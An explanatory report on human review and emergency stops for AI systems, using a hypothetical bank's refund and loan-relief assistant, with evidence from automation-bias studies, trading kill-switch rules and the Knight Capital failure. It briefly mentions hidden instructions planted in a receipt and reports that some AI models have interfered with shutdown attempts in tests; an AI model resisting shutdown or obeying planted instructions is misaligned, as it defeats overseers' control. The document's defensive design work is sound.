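IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and clear, and adding useful details such as the risk or a confidence score. Tencent's coding agent explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. For a database backup, it tells the user that the command will not modify the original data. This helps users who can't read the command, but a wrong explanation could lead them to approve a harmful one. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what the model does. The bank should therefore take the facts on the reviewer's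 screen from its own ledger and loan records, not from the assistant's summary.

The responses available to a reviewer also matter. Suppose the assistant proposes a three-month payment pause when the borrower qualifies for six. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the proposal has no good option, but one who can edit it can fix the error in seconds. IMDA recommends letting people edit an agent's plan in complex cases.

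### Whether a human reviewer makes a system safe

Human review stops a system's mistakes only if the reviewer has the right information, the competence to judge it, enough time, the authority to change the outcome and the willingness to disagree. Many governments require human oversight of the algorithms their public bodies use, and generally assume that people can provide it. Where reviewers lack these things, the requirement can do harm, because an organisation may deploy a system it would otherwise have thought too unreliable and then blame the reviewer for the errors.

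The broadest evidence on people working with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

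| People with AI, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

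This is a problem for anyone who adds a reviewer because the AI is good but imperfect. If the bank's assistant judges relief applications better than its staff do, staff corrections may lower average accuracy. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the bank's reviewers would. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who introduces errors in several easy cases and prevents one wrongful repossession may still be worth having.

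These experiments predate today's models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later trials with doctors, which seem to show a similar pattern. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using AI diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but they did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers need evidence that lets them tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but a citation can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then revise their own.

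The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the LLM gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the sources supported the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so questions with plausible but misleading sources may simply be harder. Still, the bank should expect a refusal that quotes the bank's policy to look convincing even when the policy doesn't apply to that borrower.

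Adding explanations has not reliably solved this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. X0PA relies partly on match scores and stated reasons to help recruiters review its rankings. These may help a recruiter find the relevant part of a résumé, but they are weak evidence that the recruiter will catch a bad ranking.

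### Whether expertise protects reviewers

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a category for each image. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

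| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings without a wrong suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a working product, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The figures therefore show how strongly advice can sway an expert's judgment, but they aren't a sound basis for predicting a hospital's own error rate.

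Training in AI does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The others could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors in three of the six cases.

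The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can be, since incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its unaided level.

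AI explanations may harm beginners' judgement without helping them much. Solan (2026), in *Study*, reports a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. A bank that moves its newest staff to the review desk because the assistant now does the difficult part is making a mistake, since review needs more experienced people.

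Reviewers can be trained on a system's specific weaknesses, not just on AI in general. X0PA teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual career paths and be less certain about candidates with little recorded history. The bank could likewise tell its reviewers that the assistant undervalues borrowers who have bank statements but no payslips, so that they know which cases to check more closely. X0PA's account includes no measure of whether its training helps.

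### How much time 2,000 cases take

Suppose a careful review takes three minutes and the bank has eight reviewers, each with seven working hours a day.

- time needed = 2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours
- time available = 8 × 7 hours = 56 hours
- time available per case = 56 × 60 minutes ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1.7 minutes

The bank would need 15 reviewers on duty every day to give each case three minutes, before allowing for sickness, training or busy periods. If 600 of the cases arrive in one lunchtime hour, eight reviewers would have 48 seconds for each.

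Now suppose that 5% of the assistant's proposals are wrong and the hurried reviewers catch 60% of them:

- wrong proposals = 2,000 × 5% = 100
- caught = 100 × 60% = 60
- missed = 100 − 60 = 40 a day

That comes to 10,000 missed errors over 250 working days. If reviewers also wrongly reject 2% of the 1,900 correct proposals, they add 38 errors, and the bank ends the day with 78 wrong outcomes instead of the 100 it would have without review. At a false rejection rate above about 3.2%, review would increase the total. The two kinds of error may differ greatly in severity, since a delayed refund is much less serious than a wrongly refused payment pause.

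Tired or hurried reviewers have a good reason to accept what they can't easily check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 scored better on decisions about patient care but took longer. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that an AI recommendation shortens the review.

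Extra time does not guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan averaged more than 12 minutes per case, and the wrong advice still misled them.

### Authority and willingness to disagree

A reviewer may have formal authority but be reluctant to use it. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested how professionals respond to AI that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

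One group decided alone, another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but its members followed the AI as readily as the second group followed the fair one.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Participants did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair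 AI partly to suit their own preferences, so the discrimination in the final choices came from people as well as software.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the incentive is familiar. If the bank praises reviewers for clearing the queue and questions them whenever they grant relief, they will learn to deny it.

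In an American experiment, people screening résumés often followed racially biased AI advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports on 528 people who completed 1,526 screening tasks, with four minutes in each to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Each participant worked both without AI advice and with simulated AI recommendations, some neutral and some racially biased. Without AI advice, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white men at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time, whether or not the bias matched common stereotypes.

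The candidates in the study were equally qualified (University of Washington, 2025), so participants who followed the AI did not pass over a better candidate, and they may have used its advice as a tie-breaker. People might disagree with the AI more often when the candidate it recommends is visibly worse. But shortlists often contain people of similar ability, and in those cases a small bias in the tool can decide the result.

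Wilson and colleagues found that people could still follow an AI's bias even when they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Participants who first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures links people make between race and status, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes. That gain is useful for a short exercise, but far too small to offset a strongly biased tool.

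### Where people do better

Human judgement can also make outcomes fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching, and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI-only lists, and more human deliberation led to fairer outcomes. The study examined actual recruitment, so it is more realistic than the experiments above. But the recruiters in the human-only arrangement built their own lists, which is a different task from approving a list made by an AI.

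The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* supports the same conclusion. Researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases and found that groups combining people and AI were more accurate than either alone. People and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This advantage shrinks if the person sees the AI's answer first and repeats its mistake.

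HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a lending case study that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This fits the results for birds and hotel reviews, in that people add most when they have information the system lacks. The bank's reviewers can phone a borrower and ask what happened to their job, but they are unlikely to add up three months of bank transactions better than software can.

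### Reading override rates and response times

IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight. It suggests measuring the override rate, which is the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, because a low rate may mean they approve everything without thinking. It also suggests measuring response times, since short ones may indicate automation bias or fatigue, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

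A low override rate can just as easily mean that the system is good. Consider two assistants that each send 2,000 proposals a day, with reviewers who never reject a correct one:

| | Accurate assistant, careful reviewers | Poor assistant, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors missed | 0 | 90 |

A higher override rate can also mislead. The reviewers in the staffing example reject 60 wrong proposals and 38 correct ones, so they override 98 of 2,000, or 4.9%. Someone who rejected 98 proposals at random would have the same rate but catch only about five of the wrong ones. A manager who sets a minimum override rate may get more rejections without better judgement.

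Response times are also an imperfect measure of how carefully reviewers work. Ten seconds may be enough to confirm a duplicate charge but far too little to refuse payment relief, and a reviewer can leave a case open while answering email. The bank should compare times for similar cases and look for sudden changes. If seven reviewers approve almost everything and the eighth rejects 5%, the eighth may be the only one reading the files, so the bank should investigate before correcting an outlier.

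The bank should also compare the direction of overrides across groups. Reviewers who grant relief to group A against the assistant's advice, but seldom to group B, can bring back a bias that the model no longer has. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions, which means checking outcomes before and after review.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

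To learn how many errors reviewers catch, the bank needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It can create proposals with deliberate mistakes, mix them into the normal queue and count how many the reviewers reject. The trials in medicine also planted errors in the advice. IMDA's guidance on human oversight doesn't include this test, but the test fills the main gap in the guidance's two indicators.

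With 20 planted cases a day, the bank would use about 1% of its review time and have 100 results after five days. If reviewers caught 60 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Measuring individual reviewers would take longer, because each of the eight would see only about 50 planted cases in four weeks. The margin of error for each reviewer would then still be about 14 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to identify someone who needs help but not to rank the team.

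The planted cases must resemble real mistakes. Reviewers would easily catch a £9,000 refund on a £9 purchase, but that wouldn't show whether they catch mistakes about borrowers with missing payslips. The software must also intercept every planted proposal, so that one a reviewer misses never becomes a real payment. Staff should know that the bank runs these tests, and managers should use the results mainly to fix the review screen, the training or the workload. Reviewers who expect punishment may reject anything doubtful, so the bank should also plant correct proposals and count how many are rejected.

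### Changing how people review

Reviewers judge more independently when they form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when an LLM's explanation came first. The bank can ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. It should still benefit from the AI, because doctors in the Everett trial improved whether they used AI for a first or a second opinion. But recording a decision first won't be enough by itself. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues committed to an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the LLM contradicted.

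A warning about each case may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

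This is among the best evidence for any remedy, because the trial assigned the warnings at random. It tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one mattered. The traffic light is also a model-based control, and it could turn green on a wrong recommendation if all three models make the same mistake. A reviewer who has learned to trust the light might then look less carefully than they would have without it.

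Written reasons make a decision easier to audit and may make the reviewer think. IMDA suggests requiring them for high-risk actions, before either approval or rejection. If only rejections required a reason, approval would be the easier choice. At one extra minute each, reasons for all 2,000 cases would use 33 of the bank's 56 available hours, so the bank should require them only for refusals of relief and unusually large refunds. None of the trials above tested whether written reasons reduce errors, and busy staff may paste the same sentence every time.

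Reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both. At the bank, guidance could include a rule such as "accept bank statements when a self-employed borrower has no payslips." Feedback is harder to give because the bank can see whether borrowers recover after getting relief, but not whether refused borrowers would have recovered with it. A second reviewer could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision.

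### Too many cases for the reviewers

If the eight reviewers spend three minutes on each case, they finish 1,120 a day and leave 880 unanswered. Refusing those by default would block about 836 correct proposals along with 44 wrong ones, while approving them by default would let the 44 wrong ones through unreviewed. Refusal is the better default for a large payment that the bank can't recover, but it doesn't suit a £110 refund to a customer who is short of money or a borrower waiting for relief. A temporary measure, such as pausing debt collection until someone decides, protects the borrower without committing the bank to a final decision.

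A default can't make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. The bank has to hire more people, stop using the assistant for some decisions, or send fewer cases for review. Reviewers can sometimes catch more errors when they get fewer cases. Suppose the bank can identify 1,000 low-risk cases that contain only 10 of the day's 100 errors. If it stops reviewing those, the eight reviewers have 3.4 minutes for each remaining case, and they might catch 80% of the other 90 errors instead of 60%. They would miss 18, and with the 10 in the unreviewed cases, 28 errors would pass instead of 40.

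The change reduces missed errors as long as the reviewers' catch rate rises above two-thirds, which the bank can check with planted cases. The reduction also depends on sorting cases correctly by risk. A wrong £110 refund belongs in the low-risk group, but a wrongly refused payment pause doesn't, however confident the assistant is.

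## Emergency stops

A reviewer can reject a wrong refund, but if the assistant starts paying 20 wrong refunds a minute, the bank needs an emergency stop, or kill switch, to halt the assistant itself. A circuit breaker automatically stops or slows a system when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold.

Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant pay £40 refunds to customers who are owed nothing, and the bank has set no daily total. The fault costs £800 a minute. If staff take 30 minutes to stop it, the bank pays out £24,000. If a circuit breaker acts in two minutes, the bank pays out £1,600. The 30 minutes might break down like this:

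| Stage | Minutes | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | 18 | £14,400 |
| Staff find a person with authority to stop the assistant | 7 | £5,600 |
| That person decides and gives the command | 3 | £2,400 |
| The last copy of the assistant stops | 2 | £1,600 |

The bank has lost £20,000 before it finds anyone who may press the button, so a faster button would save little.

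A circuit breaker removes most of that delay, but the bank has to choose what the breaker measures. If the bank normally pays 240 refunds a day, or ten an hour, it could set the breaker to trip at ten refunds in any two minutes. Chance alone would almost never produce that many. The breaker would stop this fault after 30 seconds, at a cost of £400. It would also trip if a billing error charged thousands of customers twice, and would then delay the refunds those customers were owed.

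A slow fault would not trip this breaker. One wrong refund every ten minutes costs £5,760 a day but raises the rate only from 10 refunds an hour to 16. The bank could catch it with a second breaker that counts refunds with no matching duplicate charge in the ledger.

### How much to stop

| What stops | Example | Who can stop it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | A conversation in which someone has hidden instructions in a receipt | The bank | One customer has to wait |
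| One agent | The refund agent, in every conversation | The bank | No automatic refunds |
| Every use of a model | All the bank's agents that run on the same LLM | The bank, if it knows where it uses the model | Several services fail together |
| A supplier's service | Every model the bank rents from one company | The supplier, sometimes on a government's orders | The supplier's other customers lose service too |
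| A whole market | All trading on a stock exchange | The exchange or its regulator | Firms whose systems work properly have to stop as well |

The bank should normally choose the narrowest stop that contains the fault. In the first few minutes, though, staff may not know how far the fault extends. Stopping the refund agent everywhere is then safer, and the bank can turn it back on for unaffected customers later.

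A narrow stop depends on good records. Article 12 of the EU's technical standards for algorithmic trading, whose UK version appears in *Resilience of trading systems*, requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. CQG, a trading software company, built a control page in response to the EU rules. According to CQG's *Emergency Controls*, users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and must confirm the request. The bank could similarly label every refund with the agent, model version and session that produced it. A ten-second confirmation step would cost about £130 in wrong refunds, which is reasonable to avoid stopping the wrong system.

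### Pausing, revoking, rolling back and switching over

A stop can do several different things to the assistant, and the bank may need more than one of them.

Pausing stops the agent from starting new steps but keeps its work, so staff can resume it easily. A paused agent still has its keys to the payment system, so the pause is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the stop has to run in separate software that the model can't change.

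If the bank revokes an agent's credentials, the agent may keep running, but the payment system rejects whatever it sends. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that modern AI systems often run across several platforms and have no single physical off-switch. Revoking credentials still stops refunds in such cases, because all the bank's refunds have to go through its payment system. But the agent can still write to customers and promise them money.

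"Rolling back" can mean restoring an earlier version of the software or reversing completed transactions. Restoring an earlier version helps if an update caused the fault and the old version still works with the systems connected to it, but it does not reverse transactions such as refunds already paid.

The bank also needs a fallback while the system is off. Staff could easily handle the ten refunds an hour, but the assistant also answers about 70 messages a minute. If each message took a person three minutes, the bank would need more than 200 people answering at once. If the whole assistant stops, a fixed menu of common answers is more realistic, with a phone line for fraud and for borrowers in distress. A backup model could handle more, but the bank would have to test its filters and bias checks on that model beforehand.

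For the refund fault, the bank should first revoke the payment keys to stop the loss. It can then pause the agent, send refund requests to staff and decide calmly whether to restore the old version.

### From the first warning to the restart

A complete stop of the refund agent might go like this:

1. The circuit breaker trips, or a customer or employee reports a fault. An alert goes to a named person on duty and shows which quantity crossed which threshold.
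2. That person already has the authority to stop the agent. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority must exist before an incident, because a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Restarting should need someone more senior. A mistaken stop delays ten refunds an hour, while a mistaken restart can cost £800 a minute.
3. One command revokes the agent's keys and pauses it. The command goes to the payment software and to the program that runs the agent, not to the agent itself.
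4. The command spreads to every copy of the agent, to any sub-agents it has started and to any refunds it has scheduled for later. Keys that expire by themselves can leave a gap here. If 20 refund conversations start each minute and each gets a key that lasts ten minutes, about 200 keys are still valid when the bank stops issuing new ones. At one refund each, they could pay out another £8,000 unless the payment software also checks a list of revoked keys.
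5. Staff deal with unfinished transactions. They cancel refunds that haven't left the bank, try to recover those that have, and correct the ledger to match. Every refund needs a unique reference, or the restarted agent may pay some customers twice.
6. The bank finds the cause, tests the repair and restarts in stages. After a three-hour stop, about 30 refunds are waiting. Releasing them all at once would trip the breaker again, so the bank could release two a minute and have staff check the first few.

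The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, in which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) meet people from banks, technology companies and universities, has discussed a similar sequence. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one group of members proposed four steps: identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls defined in advance. These steps are a sensible outline for a plan, but in a live incident containment should often come before diagnosis, because every ten minutes of investigation with the refund agent still running costs £8,000.

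### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Firms have used automated systems to trade shares for decades, so trading has a long record of fast software going wrong. On 1 August 2012, a program at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

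Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function from sending more orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When the new orders accidentally activated the old function, the counter no longer stopped it.

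Before the market opened at 9.30 am, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

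Staff had no procedure for an incident like this, so the technology team looked for the cause while the program went on trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because the old function then started running on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It did not describe any technical obstacle to disconnecting. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, triggered by profit and loss limits, but Knight had nothing similar for the program that failed.

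Two of Knight's mistakes could easily happen at the bank, although the bank's assistant is a much smaller and slower system and an LLM fails in different ways from a conventional program. An employee might restore an old prompt that no longer matches the refund rules, or the bank might show a daily limit on a dashboard without connecting it to the payment software.

### What trading rules require

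Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. In its assessment, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

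The EU is more explicit about stopping. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any trading venue. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset, at once, though a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button that controls them all. ESMA also suggests gradual procedures so that the stop doesn't disrupt the market.

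A firm needs both the European kind of control, which cancels existing orders, and the American kind, which blocks new ones, because a faulty program can keep sending orders after earlier ones are cancelled. Neither control reverses completed trades, and Knight's program had made more than four million of them by the time it stopped.

Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders themselves. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires a trading venue to cancel unexecuted orders when a member has a technical problem that prevents it from cancelling them and asks the venue to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after an official suspension. The bank could similarly give its payments team a separate way to block the refund agent, in case the fault also disables the screen that controls the assistant.

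### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also stop everyone from trading. After the crash of October 1987, the SEC and the three main American exchanges agreed to install circuit breakers, which restrict some trading when prices fall and halt all of it if they fall far enough. The review *Critical Market Crashes* sets out the case for these halts, which is that they give brokers time to contact clients and get new instructions or more money to cover losses.

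A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which researchers call a magnet effect. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. That comparison is weak evidence that the breakers caused harm, because these markets differed in many other ways.

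Most of the research concerns price limits, which bar trades above or below a set price. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus on whether limits calm trading or attract it, which is known as the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes the magnet effect to a fear of being unable to sell once the price reaches the limit. One study of American treasury bond futures found that prices tended to move back from the limit, while a study of Korean shares found a magnet effect.

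The best-known warning comes from China, which introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the breaker.

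The thresholds were so close together that anyone who had waited through the pause had a good reason to sell as soon as it ended, which fits the magnet effect. But prices were already falling for other reasons, and four days of trading can't show how far they would have fallen without the breaker.

A magnet effect occurs only when people know a stop is coming and fear missing their chance. The bank's customers won't normally know about its refund breaker, but if word spreads online that the assistant is paying refunds by mistake, people may rush to claim before the bank stops the payments. The bank should therefore keep the threshold secret, which also makes it harder for a fraudster to stay just below it.

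### The Bank of England and AI kill switches

If many trading firms use AI agents that react to the same events in the same way, a stop at one firm may not be enough. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this possibility in a speech on 30 June 2026, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She describes experiments with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank that use simulations to study what makes AI agents follow one another. This work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI causes a meltdown. Breeden reports that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so the danger is mostly in the future.

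In the speech, Breeden asked about stopping a market and did not propose requiring each firm to build a kill switch. FIN's *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* goes further and reports that the Bank is considering whether to require organisations to build kill switches into AI.

In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, published an article about the most advanced AI models. Again, the headline of Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) is stronger than the passages quoted in Ingham's *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (2026). In those passages, Bailey calls for rigorous testing before and after deployment, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thinks formal regulation may follow but should not come first. A kill switch is one way to intervene, and Bailey's two criteria are good ones for judging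 it. Neither official's statement requires a bank to install one.

Members of the AI Consortium were more cautious, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. Some thought that predefined circuit breakers might suit certain higher-risk uses. Others worried that using a kill switch to shut off one system could also block payments across the financial system. Members also noted that agents may make decisions too quickly for the usual process of alerting managers and pulling a switch. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy, and give no example of a stop that has blocked payments.

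Suppose the hypothetical bank sends refunds, salaries and rent payments through the same gateway. An emergency stop that closes the gateway would prevent £800 a minute in wrong refunds, but it would also keep thousands of customers from paying their rent. The stop should therefore sit between the agent and the gateway, where it blocks only what the agent sends.

In June, the consortium also discussed AI agents that customers use themselves. One member suggested that such agents may drive customers' behaviour on a large scale, which would call for stronger controls, including kill switches. A bank can't switch off a customer's agent. It can refuse the agent's requests, but if it refuses thousands at once, some customers will be unable to reach their money.

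### When a supplier switches off a model

The June minutes also mention that problems could spread between firms within minutes if an AI provider fails. A bank can also lose its model at short notice for legal reasons. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time and announces that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

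The US order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied by shutting off its most advanced Claude models for everyone, including Americans. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the company did this rather than try to apply a nationality rule selectively on a shared cloud service. FIN describes this as the US cutting off the UK, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The stop was much wider than the order for much the same reason that a bank that doesn't label its refunds has to stop all of them.

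The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so Anthropic is the main source for its terms. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

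The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the restrictions ended 18 days after the shutdown. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can slow the repair of security flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds, though these effects are predicted, not measured.

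If the bank's assistant had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped without warning on a Friday evening. Over 18 days, two people could have processed the roughly 4,300 refunds by hand, but staff could not have answered 1.8 million messages. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an older one would have worked as a fallback this time. That fallback would not help if Anthropic's whole service failed. A second supplier covers both cases, but the bank then has to maintain and test two versions of everything.

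### Where the 72% figure comes from

The headline of Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), a June article in American Banker, suggests that most American banks have no way to stop a faulty model. The article is based on a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks.

The survey did not ask whether banks had kill switches. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) gives the question as "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" The 230 respondents chose from four areas:

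| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% (87 people) |
| Kill-switch protocols for models | 34.35% (79 people) |
| Putting things right for customers, or preparing for adversarial attacks | 27.82% (64 people) |

The 72% is the sum of the top two rows, only one of which, at 34%, concerns kill switches. That 34% doesn't show that anyone lacks a kill switch, because respondents were choosing the weakest of four areas. Someone at a bank with an excellent kill switch could still choose it if the other three areas were stronger, and someone at a bank with none could choose reporting instead. If people had chosen at random, any two areas would have totaled about 50%.

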